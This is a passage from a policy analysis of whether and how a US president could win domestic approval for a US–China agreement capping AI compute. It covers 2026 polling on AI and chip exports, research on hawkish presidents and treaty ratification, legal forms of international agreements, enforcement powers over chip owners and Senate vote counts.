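Nvidia changed too, announcing expanded export control and national security programmes just before the hearing (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang told the senators about Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps identify and locate Nvidia's chips, though he warned that some customers and countries might refuse it. Three months earlier, ITI had warned Congress that a law requiring location tracking would make buyers distrust American products. The industry will find that argument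 harder to make now that its largest chipmaker offers tracking itself.

The controversy did not make senators more willing to limit American AI. Scott opened the hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but added that Americans opposed letting China's military use American AI, whatever their views on regulation. The controversy has weakened Nvidia, which would probably be among the most powerful opponents of a ceiling. It has also made any concession to China on chips look suspect, and a president who needed such a concession to win Beijing's agreement would have to defend it before the same committee.

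## Public opinion and the advantage of a hawkish president

Polls in 2026 support what Warren said about public opinion at the Nvidia hearing. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most also want to keep the best American chips out of China. None of the main pollsters has asked whether Americans would accept China having as much compute as the United States.

### Slower AI and fewer chips for China

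The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, starting the day Trump received Xi in Washington. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

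In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats gain little from this, since 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI.

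The best recent evidence on chips comes from the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the midterms. IANS reports that 64% of respondents wanted American semiconductor trade policy to prioritise preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24% wanted it to prioritise letting American firms sell their technology abroad. It also reports that 57% wanted the government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36% were opposed.

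Senator Banks said the survey showed that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips, but the result on that question was 57%. The survey's 64% result came from a different question, which mentioned a Chinese military advantage that few people would want to encourage.

Support for strict limits may also have fallen. The Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) put it at 65% a year earlier. Pollsters interviewed 2,507 adults but put most questions to only half of them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. If they used the same wording and a similar sample in 2026, the eight-point drop is about twice what chance alone would easily produce. Congress was moving towards tighter controls while public support for them may have been weakening.

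Other polls still show large majorities for keeping technology from China. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 1,023 likely voters would restrict advanced chip sales "when national security requires it", while 25% would maximise exports. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its wording makes the first answer hard to reject. But OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports that seven in ten people polled before the Beijing summit also wanted to stop American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The same share would reduce tariffs on China if it bought more American farm goods. Most Americans evidently accept bargaining with Beijing as long as it doesn't involve giving up technology.

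### How much the lead matters to voters

When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead, the answer depends on how plainly they state that safety could mean falling behind. Fox News did not mention that risk in a December 2025 poll question, and eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April still chose stricter rules when pollsters mentioned the risk. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that a Politico poll in September found the public split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Yet 63% of the same respondents saw a real possibility that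 AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise the lead.

In June, 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Age made a larger difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the electorate senators face probably cares more about leading than the public as a whole does.

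None of these pollsters asked directly about an AI agreement. The closest question came in May, when Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters favoured coordination by 51% to 49%. The question did not name China, and someone who wants common rules with Britain or Japan may not want a treaty with China.

The parties differ on all of these questions:

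| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| China is more advanced in AI than the United States (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| The United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | 51% | About 60% | About 40% |

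The 22-point gap on the speed of AI may be recent. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. The two pollsters used different samples and slightly different wording. But between the two polls, Trump also spoke out against slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have changed their minds as a result. If so, they might change them again if he decided to sign a limit.

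### Why these answers do not measure support for parity

Someone can consistently want both slower AI at home and no advanced chips for China. Suppose 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 57% want strict limits on chip sales. Then at least 21% hold both views, and as many as 57% may. A president could satisfy all of them by regulating American labs and tightening export controls, which might well leave the compute ratio as high as it is now.

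None of these majorities therefore shows public support for compute parity. People who say AI is developing too fast have not said whether China must slow down too, or how much compute each country should have afterwards. Those who want to restrict chip sales support a policy that, if anything, keeps the American lead wide. Even the 22% who told Pew that leadership mattered little did not say they would accept a treaty that ended it.

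Polling on military power is a worse sign for parity. In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, 87% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have the world's most powerful military, and 71% agreed that peace was more likely when America was the strongest power. Equal compute would not necessarily mean equal armed forces, but opponents of an agreement would say it did.

Many Americans also don't know that their country has a lead to give up. Only 12% told Pew that the United States was more advanced in AI, a third as many as chose China. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. Not all of these people were badly wrong, because Pew asked about AI in general, where the gap is much smaller than in compute. But someone who believes China is ahead could support "parity" as a way for the United States to catch up, then oppose it after learning that the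 United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

A useful poll question on parity would have to state the present lead, specify what would become equal, and describe both the inspections and the alternative to an agreement. A pollster could ask: "The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Under a proposed treaty, both countries would have the same limit. The United States would stop adding AI chips, while China could build up to the limit. Each country would inspect the other. Would you support this treaty, or prefer that both countries continue without limits?"

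The pollster could give half the sample a version that let the United States keep three times as much compute as China. The difference in support would directly measure how much voters object to equality rather than to limits of any kind. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The pollster could also randomly vary whether a Republican or a Democratic president had negotiated the treaty, since there is good evidence that this would affect support.

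### Why hawks can make peace more easily

Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited communist China in 1972, and the phrase "only Nixon could go to China" has become shorthand for a theory about peacemaking. Hawks care more than doves about prevailing over foreign rivals and will sacrifice more to do so. If a hawk signs an agreement with a rival, voters can infer that it is probably safe, because he has little reason to sign a bad one. They can infer less when a dove signs, since the dove may have wanted to scale back the competition anyway.

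Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments, in which they randomly assigned people different versions of a story about hawkish or dovish leaders and compared their reactions. They found that hawks were better placed at home to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Because of the random assignment, the result does not depend on whether real hawks happen to hold office at easier moments. But people answering a survey have not spent months watching advertisements against the agreement and will not lose money if it passes, so an advantage in such a survey cannot be converted into a number of Senate votes.

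A hawk may also have more trouble persuading the other country. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), Mattes and Weeks argued that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may be at a disadvantage abroad that could offset their advantage at home. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that a president who had promised "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance meant to accept a limit.

### The price of a senator's endorsement

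Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied senators rather than voters. They ran no experiment. They built a mathematical model of how a president wins approval for an arms treaty, then compared two pairs of real treaties. In the model, each politician judges a level of military spending by this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's country spends on its armed forces, and r is the same share for the rival. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second increases with the country's share of the two rivals' combined military strength. The weight g is higher for hawks.

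Suppose the country spends 20% and its rival 10%. A president with g = 0.9 would want to stay at 20% if the rival stayed at 10%, and to cut to about 16% if the rival halved its spending. A president with g = 0.4 would want to cut to 10% even if the rival cut nothing. Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will keep its word. They can take the first president's signature as a sign that it will, but not the second's, because the second president would sign either way.

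The more dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who understands defence and is known to be hawkish. The president can secure it with what Kreps and colleagues call a side payment, usually more defence spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows what the senator received for it, because a hawkish senator would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Concessions unrelated to defence work less well, since a senator who accepted them would be less credible in vouching for the country's safety. The extra concessions a dove must make are the "ratification premium". By this reasoning Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon defeated in 1968, could also have gone to China, but he would have had to make more concessions at home.

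The two pairs of treaties fit the model. Nixon easily won approval for SALT I, as did George W. Bush for his 2002 arms treaty with Russia, which the Senate approved 94 to 0. Jimmy Carter, who signed SALT II, and Barack Obama, who signed New START, both had to offer hawkish senators substantial concessions. The Senate approved New START 71 to 26. But Kreps and colleagues cannot say how many votes a hawkish reputation adds, because there are only two pairs and the treaties in each pair also differed in content and circumstances. Across all the major American-Soviet and American-Russian arms treaties since 1945, they found no significant difference between the parties in how often their presidents' treaties won approval.

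They also cannot easily separate hawkishness from party loyalty, because in their model a senator who wants to deny the other party a victory behaves just like a more hawkish one. Their voting figures suggest that loyalty matters a great deal. At least 96% of the Democratic senators voting supported each treaty on their list that a Republican president had signed and the Senate had voted on, while only 32% of the Republicans voting supported New START. A Republican president may therefore do better mainly because Democrats tend to support arms control whoever negotiates it. He would keep that advantage even if nobody thought he was tough on China.

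Public support does not reliably win these votes. Shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, yet about two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it. They ran little political risk, since 83% of the public had heard little or nothing about it. Voters would probably pay more attention to a compute agreement, which could affect local data centres and retirement savings. They might then put more pressure on senators, but not necessarily to support the president.

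### Trump and a Democratic successor

A Republican known for being tough on China should find it easiest to win approval for a compute agreement. Trump has some of that reputation. He has spent two years promising to win the AI race and has refused to slow down, so if he agreed to a limit, senators could infer that something had convinced him it was necessary.

His commercial dealings with China weaken that inference. As Feith told Congress in June, the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and then allowed them again, months before it approved the H200. The H200 decision came on the same day that the Justice Department announced arrests over the smuggling of the same chips to China (Washington Times, 2025). Some of the criticism comes from Trump's own side. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass,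 presents a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as the "America First" policy.

In the model, a hawk's signature reassures senators because he would gain nothing from a bad agreement. A president who expected farm purchases, rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue in return might sign even if he doubted that China would comply. Senators would then have to treat his signature much like a dove's, and he might need someone like Cotton or Ricketts to vouch for the agreement.

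This objection would badly damage an agreement that let China buy Blackwells, since the government could profit from the sales and most Americans want strict limits on such sales. It would do less damage to a plain ceiling on compute, which would bring the Treasury no revenue and cost American companies a great deal. Another Republican president, with a record of opposing chip sales, would largely avoid the problem.

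A Democratic successor would have more sympathetic voters but probably less credibility in the Senate. Republicans could suspect that a Democrat wanted to slow AI anyway, to protect jobs or the environment, and would accept limits on American labs even if China evaded its own. A record of voting for the chip bills would help by showing that the president did not want to strengthen China, but Republicans could still doubt that the president would insist on Chinese compliance before holding back American companies.

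A Democratic president would need the endorsement of hawkish senators, who might well ask for tighter export controls in return. In the nuclear cases, Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised more defence spending to win senators' votes. Beijing would have a stronger reason to object to tighter export controls, because they largely determine how soon China could reach its compute limit, and it could reject the agreement as a result.

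Political polarisation makes this harder, especially for Democrats, because presidents must concede more to win an endorsement and senators will accept only weaker limits. Kreps and colleagues expect that some Democratic presidents will refuse to make those concessions and will seek a form of agreement that does not need the Senate's approval as a treaty.

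## The legal ways to approve an agreement

The Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement, a treaty that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents rarely use it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which the president does not submit to the Senate as treaties. Presidents also make legally nonbinding promises to other governments.

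A president who wanted to limit compute could choose among four main forms:

| Form | Who must approve it | Legally binding? | How Congress learns of it | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | Yes | The president sends the text to the Senate for a vote | Alone, on current practice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, by passing a law | Yes | It votes on the law | Alone, unless the law restricts withdrawal |
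| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The secretary of state reports the text | Alone |
| Political commitment | The president | No | The secretary of state reports it if it is significant or a senior committee member asks, with exceptions for defence and intelligence | Alone, at any time |

The three binding forms have equal status under international law (Brookings 2020), so China would have the same legal claim against the United States under any of them. The choice among them depends mostly on American law and politics.

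### Two-thirds of the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 are present and 60 if 90 are. The president's officials negotiate and sign the treaty, the Senate votes on whether to consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify it.

Senators can attach conditions to their consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Some conditions only state how the United States interprets the text. Others, called reservations, change what the United States has agreed to do, so the other country has to accept them too. If senators insisted on exempting military data centres from a compute ceiling, Beijing could refuse or ask for something in return.

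Winning this vote does little to make a treaty last. The Constitution has no procedure for ending one. Presidents usually shared the decision with Congress in the nineteenth century, but came to act alone in the twentieth. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had that power. A lower court dismissed a similar suit by 32 members over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

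Congress had required 120 days' notice before the president left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights over its members' territory. In 2020, the Justice Department concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional. Its opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Under current practice, a president could end a compute treaty without consulting the Senate, although leaving faster than the treaty allowed would break international law.

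### Approval by both houses

A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law. Congress can pass the law after the negotiations, as it did for the 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, or authorise an agreement in advance. Opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate, so a president needs at most seven fewer senators than for a treaty, and also needs a majority in the House.

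If Congress approved an agreement in advance, the president would know how small an American lead it was willing to accept. But Beijing would read the law too, and could refuse any deal that gave the United States a larger lead than that.

The best precedent is the SALT I Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. It froze both countries' numbers of long-range land- and submarine-based missiles for five years (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)*, 2022). Nixon submitted the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was meant to last, to the Senate as a treaty. He submitted the temporary freeze to both houses of Congress, which approved it by law that September.

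Nixon took the less demanding route but still faced an argument about superiority. According to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Senate—Friday, August 11, 1972* (1972), the agreement limited the Soviet Union to 2,130 missile launchers and the United States to 1,710. Nixon's officials replied that the United States led in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology. The responsible committees in both houses approved the agreement without reservations, but Senator Henry Jackson then used the legislation to demand equal numbers in the next agreement.

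Some lawyers doubt that Congress can approve an arms agreement this way. Mulligan cites the law professor John Yoo, who argued that the Constitution requires a treaty for arms control, but also cites scholars who consider the two forms interchangeable. No court has settled the question. The Senate has an institutional reason to side with Yoo. When it consented to treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons in the 1990s, it declared that it would consider agreements setting militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as treaties. A senator who liked a compute agreement might still vote against it to protect the Senate's role.

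The State Department's guidelines for choosing the form of an agreement mostly favour a treaty here. The factors they list include whether the agreement would create risks for the whole nation, what the United States has done in similar cases and what Congress prefers. A short duration, which the SALT I freeze had, is one of the few features that would favour another form.

A congressional-executive agreement could be harder to leave than a treaty. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that President Trump could withdraw from the North American trade agreement on his own, but only because the law approving it did not restrict withdrawal. Congress could therefore write a restriction into the law approving a compute agreement. It did something similar in 1948, when it authorised membership of the World Health Organization and required a year's notice for leaving. Trump's first administration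 followed that rule when it announced the US withdrawal in 2020. But a future president might claim that such restrictions are unconstitutional, as the Justice Department already does for treaties.

### What a president can promise alone

Sole executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Richard Nixon's administration used one to end American participation in the Vietnam War in 1973, and more recently the State Department cited those powers alone as the basis for a security agreement with Ukraine. Courts are most likely to uphold such an agreement where Congress has long accepted the practice, as it has for settling claims against foreign governments, but there is no comparable practice of limiting American industry. Most executive agreements have some basis in legislation. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations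 Law Restatement* cites a finding that 88.3% of agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute.

The president must at least tell Congress about an agreement. Under the 1972 Case-Zablocki Act, the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the text of new agreements every month and explain the legal authority for each. In 2022 Congress extended this duty to political commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about in writing. Commitments made under the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

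These rules might not cover the understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit. If it rests on the Pentagon's authority, the secretary of state need not report it. If Trump and Xi agreed to it only orally, it is unclear whether anyone has to write it down, because the law explicitly requires a written version only for binding agreements. Congress might then never learn whether humans must be involved in "any" military decision or only in "major" ones. The State Department has been slow to report even when it clearly has to. In June 2026, government auditors told it to report faster and more completely, and the publisher of the legal website Lawfare is suing it over late and missing texts.

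The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best-known example of how a new president can abandon a political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and President Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty. Congress had passed a law requiring him to submit any such deal, binding or not, so that it could vote to disapprove, but opponents failed to block the agreement. Mulligan cites a legal commentator, Julian Ku, who wrote in September 2015 that the next president could abandon the deal on his first day. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and began restoring the sanctions.

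China was a party to the Iran deal, so its negotiators know how quickly an American president can reverse a political commitment. How much that risk would bother them depends on which side has to act first. Iran had already sent most of its enriched uranium abroad when Trump left the deal. Under equal ceilings of 9 units, the United States would stop building at once while China kept adding chips. If a later president abandoned the ceilings after three years, American companies would have lost three years of growth without China having given up anything it owned. Beijing would have much more to fear from a reversal if it had to dismantle chips or admit inspectors to secret sites early on.

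Trump himself still makes political commitments. The memorandum he reached with Iran in June 2026 is one, according to the State Department's report to Congress. The department has also reported a multinational understanding on the responsible military use of AI as non-binding. A political commitment would probably be enough for talks about risk or trial exchanges of chip counts, but a ceiling would face a legal obstacle that those exchanges would not.

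### Are private AI chips armaments?

Under section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, a president cannot use existing statutes to legally commit the country to cut or cap its armed forces or the "armaments of the United States" in a militarily significant way. The president must use a treaty or get Congress to pass further legislation. Congress enacted the rule in 1961 and added the condition about military significance in 1994. The original version was in force when Nixon took SALT I to both houses.

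Even if chips were armaments, a president would have two arguments for avoiding this rule. First, a political commitment does not legally bind the United States, so it arguably falls outside the wording. Second, the section restricts action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", so a president could claim to be acting under the Constitution instead. Neither argument would persuade many senators, because both would let a president make a major disarmament agreement without Congress.

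It is less clear whether the section covers commercial chips at all. A member of Congress who thought it did could cite the same chapter's definition of arms control, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 22*, which refers to "armaments of all kinds". The member could also quote the administration. Pete Hegseth listed AI computing among the country's "core asymmetric advantages", and the White House wants military "overmatch" from AI. After these statements, the administration would have difficulty arguing that cutting the country's compute was militarily insignificant.

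The opposing argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. A chip that recommends films or answers customers' questions is not a weapon, and one that Amazon owns does not obviously belong to "the United States". Steel matters in a war too, but few lawyers would call a limit on steel production a limit on armaments. The structure of the chapter also supports this reading. Section 2576, which sets out when agencies must inform the secretary of state about their programmes, lists armaments separately from technology "with potential military application". Congress evidently knew how to refer to dual-use technology, yet section 2573 mentions only forces and armaments.

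This second reading is stronger for a ceiling on commercial chips alone. It is much weaker for a ceiling on all compute in the country, because that would include the armed forces' own computers, and limiting those comes close to limiting the armed forces. A president could keep the agreement outside the section by exempting military data centres. Those terms would be legally easiest for a president acting alone, but they would make a poor agreement, because Beijing would most want to limit military compute, and either country could move chips to military sites, where inspectors could not count them.

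Courts might never resolve the question, since they often refuse to hear disputes about the form of an agreement. Congress would then enforce its own interpretation, most simply by refusing to pass the laws needed to implement a ceiling.

### Power over American companies

An agreement with China would commit the United States, but private companies own most of the chips. Amazon and Microsoft would not break American law by exceeding a national ceiling unless a domestic rule bound them. Many treaties are not self-executing, meaning American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty could try to bind companies directly, but it would still need legislation to set criminal penalties and pay for inspectors.

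Congress would have to give the government power to enforce the ceilings before an agreement took effect, because American compute is growing so fast. Suppose an agreement set equal ceilings of 9 units and took effect without that power in place. If American companies kept adding chips at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, they would have about 14.5 units after six months. The United States would then be in breach by 5.5 units, even though no official had decided to cheat.

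Some existing statutes could provide part of the legal authority an agreement would need. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models and their hardware "would almost certainly require new legislation". It lists the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, export rules and conditions on federal funding among the more promising existing powers.

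The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government contracts first when national defence needs it. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. AI chips are scarce, but these powers exist to get scarce goods to the government, whereas a ceiling would stop anyone from buying more of them. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on a threat to use the act against Anthropic, noted that Congress had designed the act's core powers for "steel mills and tank factories". CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests using the power to allocate goods only in emergencies.

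The act is also an unstable basis for an agreement meant to last years. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that a temporary spending measure extended the act only until 11 December 2026. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but allow these powers only in a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A draft of that bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control over any material's civilian distribution to one year, plus a possible extension of 180 days, so a five-year ceiling would lose its legal support after about eighteen months.

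Emergency economic powers cover transactions with a foreign connection. Since almost all advanced chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a president might try to enforce a ceiling by blocking imports. The president would first have to declare an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, which would be an awkward justification for stopping American companies from buying chips for American data centres. An import ban also would not affect existing chips, so it could not enforce a ceiling of 5 units.

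The Commerce Department could use export rules to limit what American companies install overseas. Under the November rule, qualifying American companies do not need licences for data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and the department could withdraw that exemption without asking Congress. It could not use export rules to limit data centres in the United States. Officials could instead refuse federal contracts to companies that exceeded a quota, but a company with enough private customers might accept losing those contracts.

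A voluntary arrangement has better legal support. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. That could ease the labs' worry that agreeing to slow down would break antitrust law. The arrangement would still depend on every important company joining, and China would have little reason to accept a ceiling that Meta could abandon at any time.

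A president who ordered companies to stop installing chips without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over private steel mills to avert a strike. Congress had not given him that power, and neither did his responsibility for the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concludes that authority to constrain AI research must come from Congress.

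A new law would have to define the unit of compute, make owners register their chips, divide the national ceiling among companies and let inspectors in. The secretary of state can already plan inspection systems for arms control, but can put them into effect only as the law authorises. Congress would also need to consider compensation. Under ceilings of 5 units, the United States would have to remove 4 units, and their owners could argue that the government had taken their property, for which the Constitution requires payment. Owners would have a weaker claim under ceilings of 9 units, since they would keep all their chips.

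Limits on research compute would avoid most of those property claims but could come closer to restricting speech. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research as secret would amount to censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A limit on how many chips a lab may use for research would be easier to defend if it did not control what the researchers could publish.

The need for a domestic law makes approval by both houses more attractive. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators and then, most likely, a vote in both houses on a law to carry it out. The United States took these two steps for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also restricts private industry. A congressional-executive agreement could combine them in one bill. The domestic law might matter more to Beijing than the form of the agreement. A president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress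 but cannot repeal a statute, so American companies would remain under the ceiling until Congress lifted it, unless the law said the ceiling would end with the agreement. Congress would almost certainly want that provision in case China cheated.

### Why export licences are easier

None of this applies to a president who narrows the lead by selling chips. Congress has already delegated decisions about exporting dual-use technology to the executive branch through the Export Control Reform Act, which also covers some foreign-made products (Cremean 2026). The Commerce Department opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026 by changing a regulation. The change didn't require Senate approval, concessions from American companies, or a decision about whether a chip is an armament.

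The president therefore has far more legal power to increase Chinese compute than to limit American compute. He could halve the American lead without a vote in Congress by allowing chip sales to China, but he would need one to halve it by cutting American compute. He could also promise Beijing a steady supply of export licences as a political commitment, though his successor could stop issuing them.

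The bills now before Congress would take away part of this freedom. If the ban on Blackwell-class chips becomes law, a president could not lift it through an executive agreement made on his own authority. A later treaty that applied directly in American courts might override the ban, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, courts follow the more recent one. But a president with 67 senators willing to sell Blackwells to China would probably find it simpler to ask both houses to repeal the ban.

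## Finding two-thirds of the Senate

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January 2027, so a treaty limiting compute would need at least eleven Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he would normally be the only president who could submit a treaty to this Senate. He would first have to persuade Democratic leaders, who can prevent a vote and have attacked his bargaining with China.

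### From submission to a vote

A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can recommend approval or rejection, pass the treaty on without a recommendation, or do nothing. A bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or return it to the president. A chair who dislikes a treaty can therefore leave it in committee for years.

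Delay would hurt a compute treaty more than most treaties. Suppose the president signed a treaty limiting each country to 9 units when the United States had 9, so that no American company had to remove a chip. If the committee held the treaty for two years and American compute kept growing at the recent rate, companies would by then have about 61 units and would have to remove about 52 to comply.

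Once the committee has sent a treaty to the full Senate, the majority leader usually decides whether and when senators consider it. The leader's motion to take up a particular treaty needs only a simple majority, and opponents cannot delay it, but they can prolong the debate that follows until 60 senators vote to end it. Supporters of New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, won that vote 67 to 28, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00292*.

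A simple majority of senators can change the treaty's text or attach conditions, and only final approval needs two-thirds. Fifty-one senators could therefore add a condition that Beijing was sure to reject, even if 67 would have approved the treaty as signed. In 2027, Republicans would need seven Democratic votes to do this.

The conditions on New START show what senators might ask for. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows that President Obama had to certify every year that the United States could monitor Russian compliance and would have timely warning if Russia prepared to exceed the limits. A president would struggle to certify the same about China, because estimates of its smuggled chips alone vary more than fivefold. Inspections might narrow that range, but New START's first certificate was due before the treaty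 took effect and inspections could begin.

Obama also had to consult the committee's leaders before American and Russian officials discussed certain changes to how the treaty worked, in case a change amounted to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. A compute treaty would have to revise its unit of measurement as chips changed. If senators treated each revision as an amendment, the president would need 67 votes again every few years.

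Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is due to replace the Republican Jim Risch as chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Democrats have chosen Chuck Schumer as majority leader (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Coons and Schumer have both sponsored chip restrictions, and they could keep a treaty that promised China Nvidia's Blackwell chips from reaching a vote. They would probably be more receptive than Risch to a treaty that left export controls alone, since both voted for New START and he voted against it.

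### How the test ban lost

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, went to the Senate in September 1997. The Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, did not act on it for two years. Democrats had been demanding a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, offered to hold one in a week. Helms said he was "absolutely astonished" that they refused, according to the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The next day the Democrats accepted a slightly later date.

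AIP, a physics organisation, counted all 45 Democrats and seven Republicans in favour of the treaty, which left President Clinton 15 votes short with only days to find them. AIP also relayed a *Washington Post* report that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. Senior congressional officials had learned of that assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

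Leading senators from both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but they failed on the final day, according to USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government news report. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48. Only four Republicans supported it, so Clinton had lost support since AIP's count.

Lott and Helms had held the same posts in 1997, when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. Senators had agreed in advance to take the treaty out of Helms's committee (Congressional Record, 1997), and Lott voted for the treaty. The final resolution contained 28 conditions that the Senate and the administration had worked out over several months (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A majority leader who wants a treaty to pass can get around a hostile chair and allow time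 for this kind of bargaining, but Lott allowed a vote on the test ban without allowing that time.

The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. By 1999 it had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. Those totals greatly overstate a president's chances because they omit every treaty that never reached a vote.

### The arithmetic in 2027

Before the midterms, Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and 47 senators caucused with the Democrats (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Democrats then gained nine seats. That gives them 56, including two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and leaves Republicans with 44.

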